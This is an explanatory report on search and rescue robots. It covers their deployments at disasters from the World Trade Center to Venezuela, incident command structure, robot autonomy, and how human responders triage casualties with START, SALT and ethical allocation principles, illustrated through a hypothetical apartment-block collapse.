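# Specifying goals and triage for autonomous search and rescue robots

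## What do rescue robots do, and who directs them?

Emergency services send rescue robots into disaster sites to look for people, gather information or do physical work where a person would be too slow, too large or in too much danger. Most are small drones. Others drive or walk over rubble, crawl through gaps in it, or work under water. Robots measured radiation and helped with the cleanup at Chernobyl in 1986, according to *Athena* (2026), a paper on an open-hardware rescue robot. Ground robots first looked for victims in 2001, in the ruins of the World Trade Center. For most of the time since, responders have used rescue robots to see and reach further than they could themselves. More recently, research teams have built robots that examine the injured and propose who needs treatment first.

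A victim is anyone who needs rescue, found or not, while a casualty is an injured or dead person whom a human or machine is assessing or treating. Searching for victims and attending to casualties are different jobs, and one robot often cannot do both at once.

### The machines and their tasks

Drones dominate partly because they are cheap and crews already know how to use them. In *Texas A&M rescue robotics expert shares observations from Surfside* (Texas A&M University, 2021), an interview after an apartment tower collapsed in Florida, the roboticist Robin Murphy said a typical drone cost $1,000 to $4,000, with a thermal camera, spotlights and two-way audio available on the more expensive models. A ground robot built for rubble cost around $50,000, and its owner might never need it. Drones have short flight times, carry only light loads and have trouble indoors. *Lessons from the Field*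 (Lichtenfeld, Bark and colleagues, 2026) describes how a robot team went to a German chemical plant in late 2024 to open a valve beside a reactor that held explosive gas. The fire brigade had to abandon an indoor drone flight there because the radio signal did not carry through the building.

The main choice for ground robots is between tracks and legs. In *The Current State and Future Outlook of Rescue Robotics*, a survey of research up to early 2018, Delmerico, Mintchev and colleagues describe tracked and wheeled robots as stable and simple to navigate but dependent on an unbroken path. Legged robots can step over obstacles, but they must perceive the terrain and plan each safe foothold. *Athena* notes that tracked robots also carry more. Legged robots have matured since the survey. According to *Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots* (2026), most finalist teams used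 four-legged robots in the Subterranean Challenge, an underground exploration contest held from 2019 to 2021 by DARPA, the US military's research agency.

Many of these robots are too big for the places where victims of a collapse often lie. In *Search and Rescue Robotics*, a handbook chapter on the field around 2006, Murphy, Tadokoro and colleagues write that about 80% of the people who survive urban disasters are on the surface of the rubble or readily visible, but that the majority of victims are often inside. Rescuers can search the interior with snake-like robots and tethered tracked machines the size of a lunch box. Murphy says that some can enter voids three to six inches wide, and that at the World Trade Center such robots went about 60 feet into the rubble, whereas a camera on a wand may reach only a few feet. Fire departments use small remotely operated vehicles for underwater search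 and recovery, and crews used them to recover bodies after the 2011 tsunami in Japan.

The tasks have different measures of success. Murphy and colleagues define search as a concentrated effort to find victims or hazards, which should be fast and complete without putting anyone at extra risk. Mapping covers a wider area quickly, at the resolution responders need. Structural inspection requires getting a sensor close to a damaged beam at a good angle. Robots can also relay radio signals, carry equipment, or let a doctor see and speak to a trapped person. Murphy and colleagues also envisage robots passing fluids and medicine through narrow tubing during the four to ten hours it usually takes to free someone.

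Carrying cargo by air is becoming practical. Outdoor Sports Wire's *Drones and AI Could Transform Search and Rescue* (2026) describes a Utah rescue team demonstrating a cargo drone with a ten-foot wingspan, after another pilot's drone had located the mock victims. Carrying people is much harder. Rubble may pin a crushed victim in a small space, and rescuers must immobilise the spine before moving the victim, so dragging the person clear is not an option. Ground robots also struggle to combine mobility with pulling power. *Dynamically Extensible and Retractable Robotic Leg Linkages for Multi-task Execution* (2025) presents a two-legged prototype that changes its leg geometry to switch between a fast "search" mode and a load-dragging "rescue" mode, but this work is still at an early stage.

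### One collapse, from survey to extrication

Suppose most of a six-storey apartment block collapses on a winter evening, leaving one badly cracked wing standing. The fire service has a drone with a thermal camera and a tracked ground robot with cameras, lights, a microphone and a loudspeaker. Neighbours and relatives name eleven missing residents.

The drone goes up first, to show the damage, the fires, the ways in and the dangers to the crews. At this stage speed matters more than any single rescue. INSARAG (2020), the United Nations-backed advisory group whose guidelines govern international rescue teams, divides the work into five levels, and teams on the opening wide-area survey must keep moving and leave rescues to others. (A working group was still revising those guidelines in 2025, as INSARAG's *2025 ISG Chairmans Summary* (2025) records.)

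Several groups use a drone's images. Florida State University's *FSU drone team assists in Surfside response operation* (2021) reports that its team needed under 30 minutes to fly, process and upload a new map. Crews in the rubble at Surfside downloaded the latest map to their mobile devices at the start of each shift and dropped pins on it as they searched. Incident command asked for more maps several times a day.

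Teams then rank the places to dig. INSARAG calls this worksite triage and sorts buildings into four categories. Category A is for sites with confirmed live victims whom a team could get out in under 12 hours, and B is for sites with confirmed live victims who would take longer. C covers sites with possible live victims, and D covers sites with only dead victims. Teams finish all A and B sites before starting on C. A robot's report therefore matters a good deal, because whether its microphone picks up a single voice can determine whether a site moves out of C.

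The ground robot then enters the standing wing. Murphy saw this as the one advantage of the large bomb-disposal robots at Surfside, because responders would have had to shore up the structure before going in themselves. Elsewhere, people search the pile with dogs, listening devices and cameras on poles. If they find any sign of life, a second team checks it before extrication starts.

What a search team does after finding a victim depends on its orders. Under the Kansas Office of the State Fire Marshal's *Kansas Search & Rescue Response System Operations Manual* (2023), a team on a primary search calls for others to free the person and keeps searching, though it may first treat a life-threatening injury. A primary search is a quick pass through the structures likely to hold victims. According to INSARAG, whether a team stays or moves on depends on the situation and the team's brief.

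A robot that reaches a trapped person can help by staying there or by continuing to search. If it stays, a medic can talk to the person through it, and structural specialists can watch the rubble from inside while crews lift pieces off. Murphy recalls one specialist comparing the pile to pick-up sticks, because moving one piece may bring another down on the person underneath. If the robot moves on, it may find someone else. Once crews reach the victim, they give emergency treatment there and arrange transfer to hospital. Field teams usually report at the end of the shift, and command uses their reports to change the plan.

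### The chain of command

In the United States, an incident commander has overall authority over the response and sets its priorities and objectives. An operations chief runs the tactical work. A visiting search and rescue task force keeps its own leader but works under local control. In Kansas, that leader has separate managers for search, rescue and medical care, and the medical manager is a physician. A safety officer watches for hazards to the crews.

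The Kansas manual lists no separate post for a robot operator. The closest match is the technical search specialist, who handles cameras and listening devices and reports to the search team manager. Drone teams may also come from outside. At Surfside, Florida's state task force, which worked under the county fire department, requested the university's pilots.

The command structure follows two principles. *Lesson 2 Overview*, training material from the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), calls the first unity of command, which means that each person reports to one supervisor, so nobody has to act on conflicting orders. The second is that people may give assignments only along the formal line of authority but may share information in any direction. A paramedic may therefore tell the robot's operator that a casualty looks worse, but may not redirect the robot. At the German plant,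 a member of the company's crisis team watched the video and helped the operators identify the right reactor and valve, which saved time without giving the operators a second supervisor.

FEMA's *Resources for Senior Officials* (2019) gives the safety officer emergency authority to stop unsafe acts, so an order to halt can come from outside the operator's own chain of command. When no one agency has the authority or resources to manage an incident alone, several can form a unified command, which has no single commander, and agree on objectives together. Each responder still has one supervisor.

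Search teams work less formally in practice than the charts show. For *Applying Ground Robot Fleets in Urban Search*, Zhou, Twardy and colleagues (2026) ran focus groups with eight Virginia police officers about searches for lost people. Drawing also on earlier studies, they describe small teams that decide together and revise their priorities as clues and witness accounts arrive. They criticise research on multi-robot coordination for optimising efficiency under simplified conditions while overlooking command structures and changing priorities. Their evidence concerns missing persons in towns, so it applies to collapsed buildings only by analogy, but information changes at least as often there.

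### Triage and degrees of autonomy

A mass-casualty incident is an event that produces more casualties than the responders present can treat at once. Triage of people, as opposed to buildings, means sorting those casualties by priority. Most triage schemes have a category, usually called "expectant", for living casualties who are unlikely to survive with the resources available. Under-triage means ranking someone as less urgent than they are, and over-triage means ranking them as more urgent.

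Rescue robots vary in how autonomous they are. In teleoperation, a person directly controls the robot's movements from a distance. A fully autonomous robot carries out its task without human control. Between these extremes is a wide range of shared autonomy, in which a person and the robot's software both shape what it does. Lichtenfeld and colleagues describe increasing levels of autonomy in movement. Software can first help the driver avoid collisions and tipping over, then drive to a point the operator marks on a map, and then explore by itself, repeatedly heading for the edge of the area it has already mapped.

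Their own robot did none of this. The only radio that worked over the safety distance of about 200 metres could not carry data from their research sensors, so they steered using the manufacturer's cameras. They took about ten minutes to drive the robot a short distance to a reactor whose position they already knew.

Drew's *Multi-Agent Systems for Search and Rescue Applications* (2021) counts at least 40 documented robot deployments at disasters since 2001. Four involved three or more robots at once, and only two of those four, both with marine robots, included any autonomous operation. Drew expected people to stay in the loop for the foreseeable future because mistakes, such as misidentifying a victim, have such serious consequences. *Cognitive Multi-Agent Search and Rescue* (2026) reports that many deployed systems still rely on fixed rules and hand-tuned settings that adapt badly when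 rubble shifts or a passage closes.

A robot's ability to assess casualties is separate from its ability to move on its own. A robot under full manual control could run software that estimates how badly someone is bleeding, and a robot that explores by itself could send video to a doctor without assessing anyone itself. Contest robots now both move and assess casualties on their own. In the DARPA Triage Challenge, which stages mock mass-casualty incidents, teams must find people, locate them on a map and assess them. *A Multi-Robot Platform for Robotic Triage Combining Onboard Sensing and Foundation Models* (2025) describes one entry that pairs drones with ground robots, much like the two at the apartment block. Another entry worked for up to thirty minutes at a time without human intervention, according to *Multimodal Bayesian Network for Robust Assessment of Casualties in Autonomous Triage*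 (2025). It used stand-off sensing, which means assessing a person from a distance. *A Bayesian Reasoning Framework for Robotic Systems in Autonomous Casualty Triage* (2026) explains how such a system can combine uncertain signs of bleeding, injury and alertness into one triage assessment, even when some readings are missing or contradict each other.

The case for autonomy is stronger for navigation than for triage. *Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots* argues that robots need to act without a human in the loop because a cable limits their range and is open to attack. This is a good reason to let a robot find its own way out of a basement, but a much weaker one for letting it decide who gets the only ambulance, since that decision can usually wait until the robot's report reaches a person.

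### What "find survivors" leaves open

FEMA teaches supervisors to brief a crew on the task, its purpose and the end state (how things should look when the work is done). "Find survivors" is only a task, but a trained searcher fills in the purpose and end state from experience, from the rules for that incident, or by asking. A robot working alone has only what its designers and operators have given it, and it will still act where they have given it no guidance.

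An hour into the search of the apartment block, the ground robot is in the standing wing when a woman under the stairs answers its loudspeaker. Concrete is pinning her legs. The drone's thermal camera shows a man lying still on the rubble outside. A neighbour says that a family of four lives in the basement flat, and nobody has heard anything from there. The other five missing residents could be anywhere. Someone has to decide whether to help the woman before searching for the family, who may already be dead, and whether the man outside should wait because he has not moved.

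The medical manager wants the robot to stay with the woman so that a paramedic can talk to her, but the search manager wants it in the basement. Then the safety officer sees a wall shift and orders everyone out of the wing. It is unclear whether "everyone" includes the robot, which is the woman's only contact with the outside.

If the robot does go down to the basement, steel and concrete may block its radio signal. This loss of contact with the operator is called a lost link, and the robot must then go on, wait or turn back without instructions. It may also search every space it can reach and detect nobody, though people could still be there. In an international response, the local authorities decide when to switch from rescue to recovering the dead, with advice from the rescue teams' medical staff. The order to "find survivors" includes no such stopping point, and five people besides the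 family are still missing.

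## What have robots achieved in real disasters?

The fullest record of how responders have used robots in disasters comes from Robin Murphy and the Center for Robot-Assisted Search and Rescue (CRASAR), a non-profit that takes robots and operators to disasters. In CRASAR's *The Legacy of 9/11 for Disaster Robotics* (2016), Murphy counts 49 disasters in 17 countries where responders had used robots since the World Trade Center attack. Responders used ground robots at 24 of them. Drew's later count is lower, but it rests on published field reports. Both counts show where robots were used, not whether they succeeded, and Murphy took part in many of the deployments she counts.

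### The World Trade Center, 2001

CRASAR responded within six hours of the attack. Murphy (2004), in *Trial by Fire*, lists four tasks for the robots: looking for victims, finding routes through the rubble that crews could dig out faster, inspecting structures and detecting hazardous materials. Finding routes mattered more than usual because the rubble of the towers was so dense that rescuers expected survivable spaces only in the basements, and they could not tell where to dig to reach them.

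Between 11 and 21 September, while there was still a chance of finding someone alive, rescuers called the robots out for eight shifts but used them on only four, to inspect eight voids (gaps in the rubble). The average run inside a void lasted 6 minutes 44 seconds. On one twelve-hour shift, a team searched for 13 minutes and spent most of the remaining time waiting, because the pile was often too dangerous to enter. Many rescuers had also never heard of small rescue robots and pictured the large machines that bomb squads use.

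One tethered robot drove from street level down into a boiler room and found a promising void, but its tether caught on steel bars on the way back up. Although the robot had not found a person, rescuers thought the void was worth the effort, so they shored it up, went in and collected the robot on the way.

In another run, crews had 20 minutes to look inside a network of tunnels that a crane had opened before the crane started work again. They chose a radio-controlled robot because it was more than three times as fast as the tethered ones. Seven minutes in, as the robot was returning, the radio link failed. Operators tried to pull the robot out by its safety rope, but the rope broke and they never got the robot back.

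The robots found no survivors, but they found about ten sets of human remains, according to AAAI, a scientific society for artificial intelligence. They also passed remains that nobody noticed at the time. One camera view contained three sets, but task force members identified only one of them despite watching the footage repeatedly. Firefighters in Florida later spotted the other two on the tapes. Murphy points out that nobody can calculate how many remains the searchers missed, because nobody knows how many were there. The same uncertainty applies to any void that a robot's operator declares empty.

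From 24 September, operators used the robots to inspect the foundations and the slurry wall, an underground retaining wall, because New York's Department of Design and Construction needed to know their condition. Operators also fitted one robot with a gas detector. These runs lasted longer than the searches for victims, partly because they were less urgent.

### Fukushima and other inspection work

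After an earthquake and tsunami wrecked Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in March 2011, operators needed robots to look around and take measurements where radiation kept people out. Murphy's *Humans and Robots in Off-Normal Applications and Emergencies* reports that small ground robots designed for bomb squads and soldiers opened doors, went inside, and picked up and examined objects. These were routine tasks for such machines, but a failure or delay would have had much worse consequences than usual. Operators also adapted a small drone, normally used to track vehicles in the desert, to inspect the reactor buildings. *Robots to the rescue*, an article from the US National Science Foundation, adds that drones helped determine radiation levels. A Japanese ground robot, Quince, surveyed the interior until it became stranded there.

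DroneXL, a trade news site, reports that fifteen years after the accident, palm-sized drones flew inside the Unit 3 reactor and reached the bottom, which engineers had been trying to see since the meltdown. Work on the melted fuel can take years because nobody is waiting to be rescued, so a slow or cautious robot is much less of a problem there than in a collapsed apartment block.

Murphy's best evidence that robots save time also comes from inspection. In CRASAR's *Why It is Unethical NOT to Use Robots for Disasters* (2015), she says her team used underwater robots to check a Japanese fishing port after the 2011 tsunami, and the port reopened after four hours' work. Divers would have needed two weeks to cover the same area, and none would have been free for more than six months, after the salmon season. After a mudslide at Oso, in Washington State, in 2014, drones supplied data on the ground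 and water in seven hours, while satellites would have taken two to four days. Officials used the data to decide how to protect responders from further slides and flooding. The post openly argues for using robots, but each example compares the robot with another way of doing the same job.

### Earthquakes from Amatrice to Venezuela

Responders have not always used robots to look for the many people an earthquake traps. Delmerico and colleagues report that a European project called TRADR used its robots to inspect damaged buildings after the 2016 earthquake in central Italy, which devastated the town of Amatrice.

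In Mexico City the following year, rescuers were still looking for survivors several days after a magnitude 7.1 earthquake when someone contacted roboticists at Carnegie Mellon University, who packed their snake robots within 24 hours, according to IEEE Spectrum (2017). The university reports that the robot made two passes through a ruined apartment block and found no survivors. Matt Travers, who operated the robots there, said that future versions should have gas sensors, as well as microphones and speakers to find and talk to trapped people. A robot with only a camera can easily miss someone shouting for help from behind a slab.

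There is much less evidence about the 2023 earthquakes in Türkiye. Robozaps' *Humanoid robots in disaster response*, a vendor's blog, gives them one line in a timeline, which is too little to establish what any robot contributed. The main account of robots in the 2024 Noto earthquake in Japan is Ghost Robotics' *Autonomous Robots for Earthquake Disaster Relief*. It describes how Japanese soldiers used four-legged robots to carry food, water and medical supplies, and to scout areas too unstable for people. The tasks are plausible, but Ghost Robotics is describing its own product.

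The use of robots in Venezuela, where two earthquakes struck on 24 June 2026, is better documented. Carnegie Mellon University's *Snake Robots Support Earthquake Search and Rescue in Venezuela* reports that more than 5,000 people died and rescuers brought out nearly 6,500. The university's team searched several sites around the coastal city of La Guaira between 30 June and 3 July, alongside the Venezuelan and Colombian Red Cross and a Mexican rescue team. No emergency service had arranged for the robots in advance. *'Snakebots' assist Venezuelan earthquake victims* (Stepler, 2026) reports that Beatriz Gonzalez, a Venezuelan living in Atlanta, came across an article about the Mexico City deployment and emailed the professor who had led it.

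An operator drove the tethered robot while rescue workers and residents watched the pictures from its camera. The team had trouble with its equipment and the changing conditions on site, and learned how much depends on power, communications and transport. The team found no survivors. Gonzalez told Stepler that even confirming a space was empty had "huge value", and the university says this helped rescue crews and reassured families.

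An all-clear helps when crews have more sites than they can dig, because they can move on to the next one. But a wrong all-clear could leave a living person behind, and the missed remains at the World Trade Center show how easily tired people can overlook what a camera has recorded. Neither account of the Venezuelan search explains how the team decided that a space was empty.

Drones were also used in Venezuela. Commercial UAV News, a trade publication, interviewed the head of a local mapping company whose drones surveyed three bridges from the 1950s so that engineers could judge whether relief traffic could use them. The article suggests that drones probably saved lives, but acknowledges that no public report describes one directly locating a survivor. Much of its argument is about what drones usually do after earthquakes. The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli Drones Aid Earthquake Rescue Efforts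 in Venezuela* (2026) describes a Mexican brigade using drones to look for victims in places still too dangerous for people.

### Finding people alive

There is no documented case of a robot finding a living person inside rubble. Murphy said in a July 2021 interview that no search team anywhere had found anyone alive with a ground robot (Robohub, *An expert on search and rescue robots explains the technologies used*, 2021). The accounts from Venezuela do not include such a case either.

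This is a poor result after more than twenty years, but it is weaker evidence against the robots than it looks, because human teams also rarely find anyone alive deep in rubble. Murphy (2010) notes in lecture slides that a New York task force of 82 people found six survivors in eight days after the earthquake in Haiti, or about 109 person-days per survivor. At the World Trade Center, robots searched eight voids for under seven minutes each, about an hour in total, so even an excellent robot would probably have found nobody.

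Robots have also tended to arrive late. According to Murphy's slides, trapped people's chances of survival drop off after about 48 hours. The snake robots reached Mexico City several days after the earthquake and started work in Venezuela on the sixth day. Late searches can still succeed. PBS's *Venezuelan security guard pulled alive from earthquake basement rubble after 8 days* describes how rescuers kept a man alive with food and water while they dug him out. At least one person could therefore still be saved while the snake robots were in the country, though human teams found him.

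Part of the delay comes from how few emergency services own a ground robot. Donaldson's 2025 interview *Professor Robin Murphy* describes their use of robots as still improvised, often with machines that the military has donated. Even if a fire department buys one, nobody may know how to drive it by the time a disaster comes. Murphy says that a team has about 20 minutes to get its robot running if it wants to be invited back. She recalls that for the 2007 search for survivors at the Crandall Canyon coal mine in Utah, a company had to build a new robot from existing parts and lower it down a borehole 22 centimetres wide. The six trapped miners and three rescuers died.

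Drones looking for people in the open have a better record. Thermal cameras can pick out a lost hiker on a hillside, whereas concrete blocks body heat, and the rubble at the World Trade Center was too hot for thermal cameras to be useful. Delmerico and colleagues mention drones that searched for people stranded by Hurricane Katrina in 2005, and others that have since helped to rescue swimmers. But a July 2025 article by Murphy and her colleague Thomas Manzini, listed on NDTV's *Drone Rescue* page, discusses why drones and AI struggle to find missing flood victims quickly. These outdoor cases also don't show that robots can find people under a collapsed building, which is a different problem with no successes so far.

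### Failures and human error

Murphy's book *Disaster Robotics* covers 34 incidents between 2001 and 2013, according to Robohub's *New book on disaster robotics* (2014). In an interview, *How robots are changing disaster response and recovery*, she counts 13 terminal failures among them, in which a robot failed and the mission had to stop. She also attributes about 51% of failures to human error, but that figure must cover a larger set, since no whole number out of 13 comes to 51%. When she looks into these errors, she points to the designer rather than simply blaming the operators.

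Murphy, Manzini and Peres, in *Analysis Of Human Errors In Small Uncrewed Aerial Systems*, reviewed the logs of 34 drone missions that experienced pilots flew in the first four days after Hurricane Ian hit Florida in 2022. Thirty missions succeeded, meaning that incident command received the maps or images it had asked for. But the researchers found 51 human errors, and only three missions had none.

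None of these errors directly caused a drone to fail. Most involved handling the data. Crews on 27 missions handed over files with the wrong names, so data managers had to work out what each one showed, and some material arrived late for the commanders' evening planning. Four missions produced nothing usable. In three, a software bug stopped the drone from collecting data and the crew did not fly again with a different program. In the fourth, the crew forgot to start recording and did not notice. Automating the flying did not solve the problem, as the researchers attributed 26 errors to autonomous flights and 25 to manual ones.

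Area flown is easy to measure, but it would be a bad proxy for success, because a drone that covers its whole area and returns without pictures is no use to the people who sent it. The drone's orders have to include getting the right data to the right person in time.

Tiredness made things worse elsewhere. During the 2018 eruption of Kilauea in Hawaii, Murphy reports, a sleep-deprived crew had to fly one mapping mission three times because the first two flights did not record images properly. At Hurricane Michael later that year, two squads were mapping neighbouring areas when one mistakenly marked out an area that overlapped the other's. Both drones flew as instructed and ended up in the overlap at the same height. They avoided a collision only because one crew saw the other drone and broke off its flight.

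### Wounded soldiers in Ukraine

Disaster responders have mostly used robots to look for people, but soldiers in Ukraine also use remote-controlled ground vehicles to bring back the wounded from places where an ambulance would come under attack. Much of the public evidence is videos and statements from the units themselves, which have good reason to publish their successes and not their failures. This evidence shows that such evacuations happen, but not how often they fail or how many of the casualties survive.

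There is less evidence for evacuation by air. *Aerial Drones Appear To Be Picking Up Wounded Off The Battlefield* (Newdick, 2026) describes a large six-rotor drone shown pulling a wounded soldier out of an area full of hostile drones. Newdick says cautiously that this "would be a world first", and one apparent rescue cannot show that the method is safe for the person hanging underneath. In both kinds of evacuation the machine transports the wounded, and nothing in the reports suggests that it chose which soldier to collect.

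### The goals robots were given

In these deployments, people gave robots narrow tasks, such as looking into a particular void, inspecting a wall, measuring radiation, mapping a district, or carrying supplies or a casualty. *Firefighting Robots* (Baker, 2026) adds spraying water and clearing debris. Responders remained responsible for the broader aim of saving as many people as possible. They looked at what the robot had found and decided what it should do next.

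This was partly because the robots could do no more, and partly because responders wanted it that way. According to CRASAR's review, they preferred remote control for almost every task because disasters are full of surprises, and they wanted to watch the pictures live and change the plan when they noticed something. In Robotics 24/7's *Champlain Towers Collapse Demonstrates Need for Disaster-Response Robots, Says Expert*, Murphy says that people searching for victims want robots that are easier to use, but not fully autonomous. Mapping is the main exception. Software flew the drone on many of the Hurricane Ian missions, but an incident commander still made the requests.

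There is no documented case of a robot ranking casualties in a real disaster. None of these accounts describes a robot assessing how badly a living person was hurt, and the robots that went into the rubble never found a living person. Researchers' knowledge of robotic triage comes from competitions and experiments.

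## How do human responders rank casualties, and on what principles?

In ordinary emergency care, a paramedic tries to get the best result for each patient. At a mass-casualty incident, responders seek the best result for the greatest number, and must decide faster and with less information, as Lerner, Schwartz and colleagues explain in *Mass Casualty Triage* (2008). Most responders use a flowchart, such as START or SALT, to sort casualties into four or five categories by signs they can check in seconds. Both flowcharts also depend on ethical choices about who should wait, which philosophers and doctors still disagree about.

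### START

A Californian fire department and a hospital introduced START (Simple Triage and Rapid Treatment) in 1983. *METASTART* (Franc, Kirkland and colleagues, 2021) calls it the most popular disaster triage system in the world.

The responder first asks everyone who can walk to move to one side and labels them minor (green). The responder then checks each remaining casualty's breathing, circulation and mental state, in that order, and stops as soon as one check determines the category.

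If a casualty is not breathing, the responder repositions the head to open the airway. Someone who still does not breathe is classed as deceased (black), and someone who starts breathing is classed as immediate (red), the most urgent category. Anyone breathing more than 30 times a minute is also immediate. Next, the responder feels for a pulse at the wrist, or presses on a fingertip and times how long the colour takes to return. A missing pulse or a delay of more than two seconds makes the casualty immediate, and the responder tries to control any bleeding. A modified version relies on the pulse because nobody can judge the colour in the dark and cold makes it unreliable. Finally, the responder gives a simple command. A casualty who cannot follow it is immediate, and one who can is delayed (yellow).

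Assessing a casualty with START takes about 30 seconds. START does not account for how many ambulances there are or how a casualty's condition is likely to develop, two of the weaknesses listed in the 2023 modelling paper *Development of an Anticipatory Triage-Ranking Algorithm Using Dynamic Simulation*.

### SALT

SALT stands for sort, assess, lifesaving interventions, and treatment or transport. A US committee developed SALT after reviewing nine existing systems and deciding that none had enough evidence to become a national standard. The committee acknowledged that SALT was untested too. Mayo Clinic's *SALT Mass Casualty Triage* chart presents SALT as START's replacement, but many services still teach and use START.

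The first step only sets the order of examination. The responder asks everyone who can walk to go to a set place, then asks the rest to wave. Responders first examine casualties who lie still or have an obvious threat to life, such as heavy bleeding, then those who wave, and finally those who walked. They still examine the walkers because critics of older systems had pointed out that people with serious injuries can sometimes walk. A deaf person or a small child may fail to respond and be examined too early, which the committee considered an acceptable error.

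When examining a casualty, the responder first gives any quick treatment that could save a life: stopping major bleeding, opening the airway, releasing air trapped around a lung, injecting an antidote and, for a child, giving two rescue breaths. Responders give these treatments only if they have the training and the supplies are at hand. If the casualty is not breathing after this, the responder classifies them as dead.

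Responders assess everyone else using four questions from the University of Rochester Medical Center's *SALT Triage* chart: whether the casualty obeys commands or moves purposefully, whether there is a pulse in a limb, whether the casualty is free of respiratory distress, and whether any major bleeding is under control. If all the answers are yes, the casualty is minimal (green) when the injuries are minor and delayed (yellow) when they are not. If any answer is no, the casualty is immediate (red) when the responder judges them likely to survive given current resources, and expectant (grey) otherwise.

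START has nothing like that last question. SALT also leaves more to judgement elsewhere, since it sets no breathing rate for "respiratory distress" and does not define "minor".

### Four casualties from the apartment block

Suppose four residents of the collapsed apartment block are now outside with a medic. The only ambulance can take one person right away and will be back in two hours.

Tom, 52, walked out by himself with a cut forearm. Crews then reached Lena, 31, who has a broken thigh bone and cannot walk. She breathes 22 times a minute, has a pulse at the wrist and squeezes the medic's hand when asked. Omar, 24, is the man the drone's thermal camera showed lying still on the rubble. He has a severe head injury, breathes eight times a minute, has no wrist pulse and does not respond. Crews reached Ruth, 71, last. She has broken ribs and is visibly struggling for air at 36 breaths a minute,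 but she has a pulse and can answer questions.

Under START, Tom is minor and Lena is delayed. Ruth and Omar are both immediate, Ruth because she is breathing too fast and Omar because he has no wrist pulse. START does not rank people within a category, so the medic cannot use it to decide which of the two should go in the one ambulance.

SALT also puts Tom in the lowest category, though only after an examination, and classifies Lena as delayed. Ruth fails the check for respiratory distress, but the medic thinks she will probably live if she reaches hospital, so she is classified as immediate. Omar fails the checks for following commands and for a pulse, and the medic doubts that he would survive even if he went to hospital now, so he is classified as expectant and Ruth gets the ambulance.

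### How often responders get it right

Estimates of START's accuracy depend heavily on how researchers measure it. Franc and colleagues pooled studies of people using START, most of them on simulated patients. Responders chose the right category for 73% of casualties, over-triaged 14% and under-triaged 10%. (The figures don't add up to 100% because the researchers pooled each one separately.) Accuracy in individual studies ranged from 27% to 99%. Responders correctly categorized 80% of immediate casualties but only 66% of delayed ones, the hardest category. Franc and colleagues conclude that START is not accurate enough to be a reliable disaster triage tool.

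In 22 of the 32 studies in the review, the researchers did not specify how they knew the right answer. Those who did usually relied on expert opinion. A high score may therefore mean only that responders agreed with the experts, which would not help casualties if the experts were wrong.

Two studies that used real patients' outcomes had conflicting results. After a 2002 train crash in the United States, Kahn and colleagues compared the START categories of 132 patients with their outcomes. Lerner and colleagues report that 48% of the categories were right, 49% were too urgent and 2% were not urgent enough. According to *A Qualitative Assessment of Studies Evaluating the Classification Accuracy of Personnel*, START did not miss anyone who needed immediate care, but so few patients needed it that the true detection rate could have been anywhere from 16% to 100%.

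In *Simple Triage Algorithm and Rapid Treatment and Sort, Assess, Lifesaving, Interventions, Treatment*, Bhalla, Frey and colleagues (2015) instead applied both flowcharts to the records of the same 100 trauma patients at an Ohio hospital. They counted a patient as immediate if the patient had needed surgery, a blood transfusion or a similar procedure within 12 hours.

| | Correct | Over-triage | Under-triage |
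|---|---|---|---|
| START | 55% | 12% | 33% |
| SALT | 65% | 5% | 30% |

SALT did somewhat better, but on so few patients that the difference could be due to chance. Of the 29 patients who belonged in the immediate category, the most urgent, START identified only four and SALT six. This may be partly because the researchers worked from notes and could not see the patients, and partly because someone with slow internal bleeding may walk, talk and breathe normally for an hour before needing surgery. By contrast, Lerner and colleagues describe an analysis of 1,144 trauma patients by Garner and colleagues, in which START identified 85% of those with critical injuries. The two studies' results probably differ so much because they defined critical patients differently.

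Newer tools have not clearly solved the problem. *The Ten Second Triage Tool* reports a 2026 field test in which British police, firefighters and ambulance crews sorted 37 mock casualties in each run. Responders using the new tool chose the right category 80.3% of the time, compared with 79.3% for the older Major Incident Triage Tool, which only ambulance crews used. Training seems to have mattered more than the choice of tool. Ambulance crews working alone with the new tool were right 87% to 89% of the time, compared with 73% to 78% for police and 70% for firefighters. Responders neither tagged nor counted four casualties, three of them in runs with the older tool.

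Researchers disagree about which kind of error is worse. Lerner and colleagues cite a review by Frykberg, which found that patients' outcomes worsened almost in step with over-triage. *Management of mass casualty incidents*, a 2025 clinical guideline, attributes this to people who are not critical using up staff and equipment that others need more. Bhalla and colleagues are more concerned about under-triage, because it delays care, whereas an incident commander who has called too many doctors can easily send some away. Both positions are reasonable, but they fit different emergencies. Sending Tom to hospital would do very little harm if there were ten ambulances outside the apartment block, but it could kill Ruth if there were only one.

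### Five ways to choose

People can agree on every medical fact and still disagree about who should go first, so better measurement would not settle the order. In *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions*, Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel (2009) argue that no criterion is purely medical, because acting on a prognosis always involves a judgement about what matters. They examine eight principles, five of which bear most directly on triage.

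To compare them, suppose the medic knew each casualty's chances. These figures are invented and far more precise than any real medic's could be.

| Casualty | Chance of survival if taken now | Chance if left for two hours | Years left if they survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tom | 100% | 100% | 30 |
| Lena | 95% | 75% | 50 |
| Omar | 5% | 0% | 55 |
| Ruth | 80% | 20% | 14 |

Each principle then gives an order in which to offer the place in the ambulance.

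| Principle | Order |
|---|---|
| Greatest need first | Omar, Ruth, Lena, Tom |
| Most lives saved | Ruth, Lena, Omar, Tom |
| Most years of life saved | Lena, Ruth, Omar, Tom |
| Lottery | Any of 24 orders, all equally likely |
| First come, first served | Tom, Lena, Omar, Ruth |

Greatest need first means starting with whoever will do worst without help. Hospital emergency departments work this way, and it matches a strong feeling that nobody should abandon a dying person. But it ignores what treatment can achieve. If Omar takes the ambulance, the medic can expect 2.00 of the four to survive, barely more than the 1.95 expected if it left empty. The principle also tacitly assumes, according to Persad and colleagues, that the shortage will soon pass and those who wait can have their turn later, but Ruth may not get a later turn.

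To save the most lives, the medic has to compare how much the ambulance would raise each casualty's chance of survival. It would raise Ruth's by 60 percentage points, Lena's by 20 and Omar's by 5, so sending Ruth gives the most expected survivors, 2.55. This principle counts every life equally, so the medic does not have to compare a young person's future with an old person's. The Sacco method, an alternative to START, uses similar reasoning, with a computer working out the order of transport from casualties' scores and the available resources.

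Ranking by years of life reverses the top two. Lena's smaller gain, multiplied by 50 years, comes to 10 expected years, against 8.4 for Ruth. Persad and colleagues describe a starker case in which a rescuer can save either one 20-year-old with 60 years to live or three 70-year-olds with ten years each. Saving the three saves more lives but half as many years. The researchers think both totals matter but neither is enough alone, partly because a total doesn't show how the years are shared out. An extra year may matter more to someone who has lived fewer years.

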